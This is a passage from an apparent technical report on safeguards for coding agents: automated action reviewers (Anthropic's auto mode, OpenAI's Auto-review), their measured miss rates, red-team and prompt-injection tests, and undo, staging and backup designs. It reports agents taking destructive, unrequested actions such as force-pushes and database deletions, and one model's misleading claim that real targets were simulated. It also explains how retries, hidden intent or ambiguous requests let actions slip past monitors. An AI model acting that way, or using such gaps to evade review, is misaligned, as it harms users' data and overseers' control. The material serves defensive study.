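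Claude Code also removes tool results, where prompt injections arrive, from what the reviewer reads. If a file tells the agent to post the project's passwords to a web address "for validation" and the agent obeys, the reviewer sees the agent's command but not the file. The command sends passwords to an address the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to block it. Before the agent reads a tool result, a separate program scans it for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

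Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs for the reviewer. It did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's explanations and the tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

The drawback is that the reviewer lacks some of the facts it needs to judge an action. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts, such as whether an upload is going to a public or a private code repository. But those facts would not have helped at DataTalks.Club. The reviewer might have required Grigorev to ask for `terraform destroy` by name, and he would probably have done so, because he would not have known that the agent had replaced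 the list of resources. The reviewer would not have had that information either.

Delegating work to a helper agent creates another gap. The helper receives its instructions as a user message, so whatever the main agent asks for looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the main agent hands it over, and reviews the helper's actions again before the helper returns its results.

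### After a denial

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. The agent therefore usually has to retry only once after a false alarm. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if it is running from a script with no user present.

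These limits matter because an agent that keeps trying may eventually succeed. If each attempt independently had a 17 percent chance of getting past the reviewer, an agent would get through within three attempts about 43 percent of the time and within twenty attempts about 98 percent of the time. The true figures should be lower, because a reviewer that blocks one version of an action will probably block a similar one.

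If the reviewer fails to give a usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. The user can look through recent denials and tell the agent to retry one. In auto mode, a person still has to approve certain actions, including any the user has asked to confirm personally.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real overeager actions that employees refused at the time or somebody flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

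| Stage | False alarms on real actions | Misses on real overeager actions | Misses on synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it can't reduce misses. It cut false alarms by about 95 percent, but the miss rate on real overeager actions more than doubled.

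The 17 percent miss rate is the most realistic figure, because the agent attempted these actions during ordinary work. But it is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The set also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for this behaviour, points out that vendors' tests cover one agent on a closed set of cases.

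In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting history the user never asked it to change. In other cases the user had approved something similar earlier, and the reviewer treated that as lasting consent. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

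### What the rates mean when danger is rare

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. With the March rates:

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

misses = 10 × 0.17 = 1.7

The reviewer blocks about 48 actions, and only about 8 of them are dangerous. A user who checks the denials will therefore find mostly harmless commands, and may start to override denials out of habit, as people do when they approve prompts.

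The fast filter alone would produce about 849 false alarms and 0.7 misses. Adding the reasoning check avoids about 809 of those false alarms but results in about one more miss. If a false alarm costs 10 cents in delay and computing, the check saves about $81, so it is worthwhile only if the average missed action does less than about $78 of damage.

On those numbers, the reasoning check seems a poor tradeoff for anyone whose agent can reach a production database, but users would soon turn off a reviewer that blocked one harmless action in twelve, and then all ten dangerous actions would go through. A company could get some of the benefits of each approach by using the full process for ordinary commands and sending anything that touches production to a person as soon as the fast filter flags it.

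### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex asks for approval only when an action would cross the boundary of its sandbox. With Auto-review, another Codex agent answers that request instead of a person. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

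This reviewer doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, so Codex could ruin the project folder without triggering a review. Auto mode has a similar but narrower gap, because it reviews most shell commands but not edits to project files.

The two reviewers also work from different information. According to OpenAI's user guide, *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer reads tool results and the messages the agent shows the user, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, as long as it changes nothing. It could therefore check where a job number came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written.

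Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve a single retry of that exact action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can deny it again if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial.

Auto-review missed 9.7 percent of synthetic overeager actions (a recall of 90.3 percent), while auto mode missed 17 percent of real ones. This doesn't show that Auto-review is better, because synthetic cases may be easier to recognise. Results also depend on which harms a test includes. Auto-review blocked 99.3 percent of prompt-injection attacks that ran code, stole secrets or uploaded files, but only 90.2 percent when the test also included deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

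### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on the kind of request it handles worst in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts for server-maintenance tasks where the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the risk was not. In attempting these tasks, the agents took 253 actions that changed something.

Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far. One reason was that 36.8 percent of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the reviewer does not check. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The reviewer also missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous actions it did examine, and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

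Ji and colleagues say that their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Their miss rate is therefore much too high an estimate for ordinary use. It applies better to vague requests such as "clear out the old stuff", where the user leaves the agent to work out what that includes.

A reviewer can also fail because the command's text doesn't reveal what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a standard command for rebuilding a program. It deletes temporary files in one project but source code in another, because the projects' Makefiles contain different instructions.

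Wu, Chen and colleagues tested the rules and procedure of Anthropic's auto mode, but used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to make the decisions, so their results do not measure Anthropic's own reviewer. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly damaged a file. Harm occurred in 71.6 percent of these tasks without any review and in 62.7 percent with auto mode. On SABER, a broader benchmark where the dangers were easier to see, the figures were 19.7 and 14.8 percent.

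Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in a container with no network access. It gives the reviewer a short report of what the command did, and then keeps or undoes the result. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer, with the same models, harm on the hidden-damage tasks fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent. Each task also had a harmless version, and the share of these wrongly blocked fell from 3.9 percent (four tasks) to 2.0 percent (two tasks).

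The same researchers designed both Caper and the 102 tasks, so the comparison favours their approach. Their method also can't safely test a command that has to change something outside the container, such as a request to a cloud provider's API, so it would not have let a reviewer see the deletion of PocketOS's volume and then reverse it.

### Tests in the summer of 2026

In a two-week pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to find out which ones auto mode missed. It shared successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to improve the reviewer by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. Across both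 sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because the first set includes the attacks Anthropic used to improve the reviewer.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates, so these figures come from Anthropic. Neither company says who paid for the pilot. Apollo lists open problems, such as when a reviewer should step in. A reviewer that blocks a risky change as soon as the agent writes it will stop work that would never have caused harm, but one that waits until the agent runs or publishes the change has fewer chances to prevent damage.

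Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Nearly all of this difference came from the agents, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic's reviewer is better. Without a reviewer, attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time against the Claude models and 19.03 percent of the time against Sol, which left Anthropic's auto mode almost nothing to block. OpenAI's Auto-review prevented about 69 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is arguably stronger evidence that a reviewer helps. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

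The perfect score applies only to those 72 scenarios. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he said beat auto mode 80 percent of the time. Willison also reported that in a few runs the reviewer blocked Claude's attempt to clean up.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions for review, and all came from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session for how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions.

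This comparison is limited because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose serious harm occurred in 6 of every 100,000 sessions in both modes. If Anthropic's systems flagged 95 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the shares would still be 6.3 and 2.4 percent. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends that people personally review important changes to production systems, so manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

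| Test | Who ran it and who paid | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March | Anthropic, on its own product | Real overeager actions missed | 17% |
| Auto-review, April | OpenAI, on its own product | Synthetic overeager actions missed | 9.7% |
| Ji and colleagues | Independent researchers | Excessive actions missed after ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues | University researchers with a rival design | Hidden-damage tasks that ended in harm | 62.7% |
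| Apollo pilot | Apollo with Anthropic; funding not stated | Synthetic attacks missed after improvements | 7% |
| Trajectory Labs | Trajectory Labs, paid by Anthropic | Injection attacks that succeeded | 0% for auto mode, 5.83% for Auto-review |
| Flagged sessions | Anthropic, on its own product | Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 2.4% with auto mode, 6.3% with manual approval |

The results can't be ranked because they measure different things. Some rows count the reviewer's mistakes, while the Trajectory Labs row counts attacks that got past both the agent and the reviewer. The last row counts sessions, each of which may contain hundreds of actions. The difficulty of the cases matters at least as much, since auto mode's miss rate has ranged from 5.7 percent on synthetic data leaks to 81 percent on ambiguous requests. A company choosing a reviewer would learn more by testing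 candidates on commands from its own logs.

### One model judging another

Reasons to distrust an agent's judgement can also apply to the model that reviews its actions. In March, auto mode's reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was closely related to the models it was checking. Models from the same family may miss the same problems.

Trębacz and colleagues reply that the two models have different jobs. An agent works to complete the user's task, which pushes it to treat a request for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer has no task to finish and only has to judge one action. In auto mode, the reviewer also works from different information. Mythos 5 kept writing that its targets were simulated while it attacked real companies, and such comments can't mislead a reviewer that never reads them.

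If the agent attempts a dangerous action with probability p, and the reviewer misses such an action with probability m, the chance that one gets through is:

p × m

This is correct only if m is measured on actions that agents actually attempt. If both models tend to make the same mistakes, the reviewer will miss more of these actions than it would in a random sample of dangerous ones. Anthropic's 17 percent meets this condition, because each of the 52 actions had already got past the agent's own judgement. By that measure, the reviewer stops about five in six of the agent's overeager actions. The reviewer's judgement is still only partly separate from the agent's, since in the typical miss both models treat the same vague request as permission.

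Neither developer claims that its reviewer provides a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. The company is fixing these weaknesses but doesn't expect this kind of system ever to provide certainty. It also warns against relying on Auto-review to stop a model deliberately hiding its intentions, since such a model could write an innocent-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

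Even auto mode's strictest rules are written in natural language, which a model has to interpret. For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells companies to use a different setting, in which ordinary software blocks matching commands before they reach the reviewer. Like other fixed rules, this block can miss the same command if it is written another way.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but points out that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He also wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm, so that safety depends less on the reviewer being right.

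## Reversible actions and backups

Human approvers and automated reviewers both let some dangerous actions through, so it matters whether the damage can be undone. Of the public incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that made clear whether the files could be recovered, 40 percent described a permanent loss, 29 percent described damage that took a lot of work to fix, and 31 percent described damage that was easy to fix. Permanent losses are probably rarer in everyday use, because people are more likely to report serious damage than minor damage.

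Undo has one advantage over the checks in earlier sections, which is that nobody has to recognise the danger in advance.

### What exact reversal requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring things exactly as they were:

- a complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action;
- the party responsible for the action can write that state back without anyone else's help;
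- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An agent's action is fully reversible only if the earlier state is recorded, the operator can restore it, and restoring it undoes the action's effects. Suppose an agent changes a price in an online shop from $20 to $2. The shop's log shows the old price, but the operator can't restore it if only the shop's web agency can edit prices. If a customer has already bought the item for $2, correcting the price won't reverse the sale.

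Waghmare and Sufi use these requirements to sort tool calls into five classes. The examples come from their paper.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Listing the edits waiting to go into a project's history | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements are met | Saving edits to a project's local history with git | Act, then tell the user |
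| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table, which can leave a small internal record behind after its removal | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that may contain an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or offset the effect | Sending content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the stored message | Never act without explicit authorisation |

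One tool can fall into several classes depending on its arguments, so the software that assigns the class also reads them. Its rules for doing this need to be narrow, because a database query that starts with `SELECT` normally only reads data but can call a function that changes it. Any tool the software doesn't recognise counts as R4.

A company can sometimes move an action into a safer class by saving the current state first. Waghmare and Sufi put a tool that writes to a small database in class R4, because it makes each change permanent before it replies. Saving the old values beforehand let them restore those values later. The software lowers the class only after it receives confirmation that the copy exists, and it never lowers the class of a disclosure.

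### How well the classes work

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4, so they classed 57 percent of the 203 tools that change something as irreversible. These are draft labels for a selection of tools and don't measure how often agents use each one.

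The protocol already lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Using those labels led to a different class for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. Neither label indicates that an action has a known remedy, so no tool ended up in R2.

To test the classes as a safeguard, Waghmare and Sufi worked out where their software would have held an action for approval in 2,158 recorded agent runs. An attack had succeeded in 47 of these runs, and in 29 of those they could link it to a particular action. Their software would have held all 29 actions, while a simple rule requiring approval before every write would have held 18.

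The difference came entirely from how the two methods treat web requests. An agent can leak data by opening a web page, even though this looks like reading, because it can put the data in the address. Once an agent had read any data, the software treated later requests to unapproved addresses as possible disclosures. When web requests were counted as ordinary reads, the software also held only 18. The result is good evidence for controlling outgoing traffic, but it provides little evidence on whether sorting actions by reversibility prevents harm.

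The classes also didn't reduce the number of prompts. Over 1,209 runs without an attack, the software would have produced 1,904 prompts and the simple rule 1,895.

The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of them and rated 148, and his ratings matched the draft on 75. His review was not independent, because he co-wrote the paper and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. When he disagreed with the draft, he chose a more severe class 67 times and a milder one 6 times.

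The disagreement was greatest over R1, where it matters most because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change things without asking. Of the 31 tools in R1, Sufi kept just one there. This is partly because the boundaries are vague. If an edit sends a colleague an automatic notification, one reviewer may consider only the edit, while another may conclude that somebody has now seen the change. A company adopting the classes should settle such questions first and test the undo procedure for every tool it places in R1.

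### Previews and staged changes

A preview shows what an action would do without doing it. Terraform, the program that deleted DataTalks.Club's database, has a `plan` command that lists everything it would create, change or delete. Terraform can also save the plan and carry it out exactly later, whereas a fresh run might do something different if the resources have changed since. A preview helps only if someone reads it, and many tools don't offer one.

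Staging lets the agent do the work, but on a provisional copy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a file system that works like this:

1. The agent runs a command that changes or deletes files.
2. YoloFS keeps the changes in a separate store. The agent sees the new version, while the real files stay as they were.
3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot.
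4. At the end, the user reviews all the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't do this itself.

The YoloFS evaluation used 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden, damaging side effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, for example when a deployment script deleted the source folder, but the real files were still intact and the user could reject the change.

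On 112 ordinary tasks, YoloFS also cut interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with about the same success rate. Staging makes actions reversible, so the agent has less to ask the user about. Sorting actions into classes didn't achieve this, because labeling an action doesn't reduce its risk.

The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot. After a long session, a user might have hundreds of changed files to review and accept them all without looking. YoloFS also covers only files, so a command that deletes a cloud database through the provider's API takes effect immediately.

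### Version history and delayed deletion

Many programmers rely on git to recover old versions of their work, but git keeps its history in a folder inside the project, so an agent can delete the history along with everything else. A copy of the history on a server protects against this if the agent's account can't rewrite it there. Git also leaves out files that the developer has set it to ignore, which often include settings and passwords.

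Some coding agents keep their own history. OpenDev, the open-source agent that Bui describes, logs the last 50 file changes and can undo them with one command. The log covers only changes made with its own editing tools and would miss a file that a shell command deleted, so OpenDev also takes a git snapshot at each step that modifies files. *GoEX* (2024), an early proposal for undoing language models' actions, suggested a similar approach for services with no undo function. For example, the software would save a copy of an email before deleting it.

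With delayed deletion, a service hides data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours. Amazon's key management service waits at least seven days before destroying an encryption key, because destroying it makes everything encrypted with that key unreadable. The delay must be outside the agent's control. Amazon's service for storing passwords also has a recovery period, but a caller with permission to delete can skip it by adding an option to the request.

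One action often sets off others, each with its own deadline for reversal. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services state their deadline in each reply and that software pass on the earliest one. If a cancelled order triggers n further steps, and step i can be undone until time tᵢ, the whole cancellation can be undone until:

t = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

After a cancellation, a shop might have 24 hours to reverse the refund but only one hour to stop the warehouse from reselling the item. A reviewer who checks cancellations every evening would miss most of the one-hour deadlines.

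### Transactions and compensating actions

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If a bank's software takes $100 from one account and then crashes before adding it to another, the database cancels the withdrawal. *Cordon* (2026) uses transactions for changes to an agent's local files and settings. The agent works on a provisional copy, which Cordon either applies or discards as a whole. If a tool call would change something Cordon can't restore, Cordon either blocks the call or records that the change can't be undone.

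Transactions rarely work across companies, because an airline won't hold a seat open while the agent negotiates with a hotel. The usual substitute is a saga, a pattern from 1980s database research in which each step takes effect at once and has a matching compensating action. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply it to a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and a flight home. Call the bookings T₁ to T₅ and their cancellations C₁ to C₅. If the Cologne hotel turns out to be full, the sequence is:

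T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄ fails, C₃, C₂, C₁

The software cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight, in that order. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. It has to save the booking numbers and cancellation terms outside the model's conversation, because the model might lose track of details kept only in the conversation.

If the cancellations cost $10, $40 and $150, the traveller has lost $200 and has no trip, so this is not the return to the original state that Chang and Geng describe. It is better to check that the Cologne hotel has a room before booking anything, and to buy any non-refundable ticket last. Chang and Geng's experiments tested planning, such as coordinating a family dinner after a flight delay, so they don't show how reliably an agent would cancel real bookings.

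A compensating action can fail too, for instance if the agent needs to cancel a hotel booking and the hotel's website is down. Before the agent acts, *POLAR* (2026) looks for a sequence of tool calls that would reverse the action. It checks that sequence against the current state but doesn't fully simulate the state after the action, so a sequence that looks valid beforehand may no longer work when the agent needs it.

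Few agents have any of these safeguards. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that rollback is the rarest capability it examined, and that rollback of effects on outside systems is rarer still. Common benchmarks measure whether an agent acted correctly, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a mistake, so developers get little credit for making that possible.

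### When someone else has changed the data since

Suppose an agent puts a mistake in a shared price list at 10:00, and a colleague corrects a different part of the list at 10:20. At 10:40, someone notices the agent's mistake and restores the copy from 9:59, which removes the mistake but also erases the colleague's correction.

Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit. The simplest is to restore the whole file. A more careful method restores it only if nobody has edited it since. A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's changes. They tried each combination on four test files, and all four gave the same result.

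| Later change by a colleague | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Undoes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

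So the merge helps only when the edits don't overlap. When they do, a person has to decide which text is right.

The same problem affects project histories and databases. In one test with git, a contributor made a commit after the agent did, so the usual command for undoing the latest commit removed the contributor's work and left the agent's. In another test, the agent created a table and somebody added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the new row. A check that only compares the restored database with the original would pass.

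A database can avoid some of these losses by making the reversal conditional. If an agent changed product 7 from $20 to $25, this command changes it back only if the price is still $25:

```
UPDATE products SET price = 20 WHERE id = 7 AND price = 25
```

If a colleague has since set the price to $22, the command does nothing, and software can report the conflict. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, conditional updates like this never overwrote later work. But the tests allowed only one change at a time, so they don't cover a colleague saving a file during a rollback.

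Edits in different places can still conflict. In an example from *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running several coding agents on one project, one agent renames a function on line 1 while another calls it by its old name on line 40. The edits merge without an error, but the program no longer works. Aegis OS can run a check, such as compiling the code, on the merged copy before it changes the real files. Ordinary documents can't be compiled, so if one person changes a contract's currency and another changes an amount, a merge will accept both edits and somebody has to notice that the total is wrong.

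### Restoring an agent can repeat a payment

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which record the conversation and the agent's progress, so that the agent can resume after a crash. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what the agent knows, which software can always roll back, from the state of the outside world, which software can roll back only in part. Restoring a checkpoint can therefore erase the agent's record of a payment without cancelling the payment.

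Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500, and the framework saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a reference number for the payment, and the bank transfers the money.
3. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt. The service sends back a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
4. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the payment.
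5. The agent pays again, this time with a different reference number. The bank sees a new payment, and Bob has $1,000.

The bank's check for duplicates failed because the restored model wrote its request again from scratch. In tests with a simulated bank, all ten restored agents paid twice, while none of the ten that ran without a restore did. Bob could also cause the crash on purpose, repeatedly.

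Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a used approval. In another example, a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token and deletes the records. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to before the deletion and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The agent still has the token and has no record of using it. The attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, and failed when the server kept a list of used tokens.

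Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a small model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, the agent would get the earlier reply and the action would not run again. If it differed, for example by naming another recipient, the software would block it until someone confirmed that it was a new action. Zheng and colleagues have not built this yet, and the comparing model could make mistakes.

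A simpler precaution is for ordinary software to create the reference number, store it outside the checkpoint and reuse it for every attempt at the same step. The receiving service must also check for repeats. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 tasks in which a service carried out a request but its reply got lost. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the effect in 53 percent of runs. Fixed reference numbers lowered this only to 45 percent overall, because just three of the 12 services recognised them. There were no duplicates with those three. The main tests used two small models, but duplicates depend more on the service than on the model, so a more capable agent would still need a way to find out whether its first request had succeeded.

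Developers can't assume that their framework will resume an interrupted agent without repeating its actions. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five popular frameworks and found no two that behaved alike. CrewAI repeated finished work after restoring a checkpoint, although its documentation says it doesn't. LangGraph avoided repeats after a pause for human input but not after a crash. Khan also had several processes resume at once from a single human approval. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action, so one approval could lead to several payments. Khan's fix is to make each process claim the approval in shared storage before it acts. Only one claim succeeds, and the other processes are refused.

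### Backups the agent cannot delete

Backups are for damage that staging and version history don't cover. They have to survive whatever destroyed the original. PocketOS's recent backups were stored on the deleted volume and appeared to have been lost with it. A live duplicate of a database protects against a broken disk, but it can't replace a backup because it copies a mistaken deletion within seconds.

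Backups are safest in a separate account that the agent has no credentials for, ideally with a different provider. A backup program with its own identity can read the live data and add new copies to that account, without permission to delete or overwrite old ones. Tools that manage the live systems should have no control over the backups either. Grigorev removed that control at DataTalks.Club.

Some storage services can block everyone from deleting a file. Object Lock, a feature of Amazon's S3, protects a stored file until a chosen date. In its weaker mode, users with a special permission can remove the protection early. In the stricter mode, not even the account's owner can do so without closing the whole account. An agent that found the owner's password could still do a lot of damage, but it couldn't delete individual copies locked in the stricter mode.

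If a company keeps only its latest seven backups, any program that can create backups can push out the good ones by making seven copies of damaged data. Keeping every copy for a fixed number of days avoids this.

Backups should be kept for longer than people take to notice a problem. In the reports collected for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, most users noticed the harm at once, but in about 10 percent of the cases where the timing was known, they noticed only later. Amazon's managed databases keep automatic backups for at most 35 days. If an agent wrongly merges two customers' records and nobody notices for three months, all of those backups will contain the error. A company could keep daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year, which is about 42 copies. It could then restore only those two customers' records from an old copy, because restoring the whole database would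 erase three months of other people's work.

Keeping backups for a long time conflicts with privacy. When a customer asks a company to delete her data, copies may remain in dozens of backups, and locked backups can't be edited. The company needs to keep a separate list of deletions so that it can repeat them after any restore.

### Testing a restore

A backup program can report success every night while saving an empty folder. To find out whether a backup works, someone has to restore it, as the nightly job that Grigorev set up now does. A useful test has several steps:

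1. Restore the latest copy to a new, isolated database, using only the credentials and instructions that would be available in an emergency.
2. Compare the number of rows in the main tables with the live system, and check the date of the newest record. An empty database restores without errors too.
3. Start the application on the restored copy and try a few common operations, such as looking up an order.
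4. Record how long everything took.
5. Delete the test copy, which contains real customer data.

The first step often reveals the most awkward problems. The key that decrypts the backups might be stored only in the account the backups are supposed to protect, or the one engineer who knows the procedure might be on holiday. An agent can help run the test, but it should work on the restored copy and have no access to the backups.

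### How much data and time a company can lose

Companies usually set two targets for recovery. The recovery point objective is how much recent data they are willing to lose, measured in time, and the recovery time objective is how long they can be without the system.

With periodic backups, the oldest a company's latest complete copy can get is:

maximum data loss = time between backups + time to complete a backup

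Suppose a shop starts a backup every midnight, and each one takes an hour. If an agent deletes the database at 12:59 am, the new backup is unfinished and the last complete one is almost 25 hours old. At 100 orders an hour, the shop loses nearly 2,500 orders. Amazon's managed databases also save a continuous log of changes, which typically lets users restore the database to a point within the last five minutes. That would cut the loss to about eight orders, as long as the agent's deletion doesn't also remove the log.

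Restoring a backup also takes time. At 100 megabytes a second, copying back one terabyte takes about 2.8 hours. If the staff need 20 minutes to notice the problem, 30 minutes to decide what to do and an hour to check the result, the shop is closed for more than four and a half hours. A faster connection shortens only the copying, while clear instructions and regular practice shorten most of the other steps.

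A restored database also no longer matches the outside world. The shop's payment provider still has records of the missing orders, which customers have paid for. The restored data may also include queued refunds that the shop has already sent. If its agents start work immediately, they could send those refunds again, just as an agent restored from a checkpoint repeats a payment. The shop should keep its agents switched off until someone has compared the restored records with the payment provider's.

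### What no copy can restore

Restoring a backup does not undo a leak. Replacing a leaked password is a good compensating action, but there is none for a leaked medical record. This is why YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads certain files, although it lets the agent edit most others freely.

Sent messages are also hard to undo, though on a smaller scale. A sender may be able to delete an internal message before a colleague opens it, but after an email to a thousand customers, the best remedy is usually a correction. Holding each message for a few minutes before sending is much more effective than trying to recall it.

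A refund may not fully reverse a payment, because it depends on the recipient or the bank cooperating, and fees or exchange rates may reduce the amount returned. *NaSh* notes that a cloud provider may also be able to undo an action without undoing the charge for it. If an agent rents a thousand servers by mistake, it can shut them down, but the company using the agent still owes for the hours they ran.

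An agent may be able to restore a setting on physical equipment without being able to undo the effects of having changed it. An agent that switches off a laboratory freezer can switch it back on, but the samples may have thawed. Waghmare and Sufi put physical changes in R3 at best, since someone usually has to inspect the result in person. For such equipment, a fixed limit on the permitted temperature is more useful than any record of earlier settings.

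For all these actions, the agent should stop for approval before the irreversible step. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) similarly runs an independent check before every action, and also saves copies so that actions the check wrongly allows can be undone.

### Whether easy undo invites riskier delegation

People may take more risks when they believe that they can undo a mistake. Suppose a user delegates n risky actions a month, each goes wrong with probability p and does damage D, and undo recovers a share u of the damage. The expected loss is:

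n × p × (1 − u) × D

If a user's agent takes 100 risky actions a month, with a 1 percent error rate and $5,000 of damage per error, she loses $5,000 a month on average without undo. An undo function that recovers 90 percent of the damage lowers this to $500. If she then delegates ten times as many risky actions, her average loss returns to $5,000. She might reasonably accept that, since the agent is doing ten times as much work. The greater danger is that she thinks undo recovers everything, when it covers only files and her agent has started sending emails.

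No study in this area has directly tested whether an undo button changes what people delegate, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent for five everyday tasks. The students gave it a lot of freedom with low-stakes tasks such as finding a file or planning a schedule. They trusted it least to email a professor, and their wish to approve that action first averaged 4.65 on a five-point scale. This suggests that people consider whether they can take an action back. But the email was also the only task where someone else would see the result, so the results don't separate the two reasons.

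*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) suggests otherwise. Its participants could manage records themselves or ask an assistant, and the researchers expected them to use the assistant less for riskier operations. Instead, participants used it slightly more for deleting records than for updating them. If people pay little attention to risk, an undo function may not change their behaviour much, and most of its benefit will remain.

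Designers can reduce the danger in either case by telling users, before the action runs, what they can undo and for how long. A message such as "You can restore these files until Friday, but not the three emails" would give the user a reason to check the emails.

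## How the layers combine

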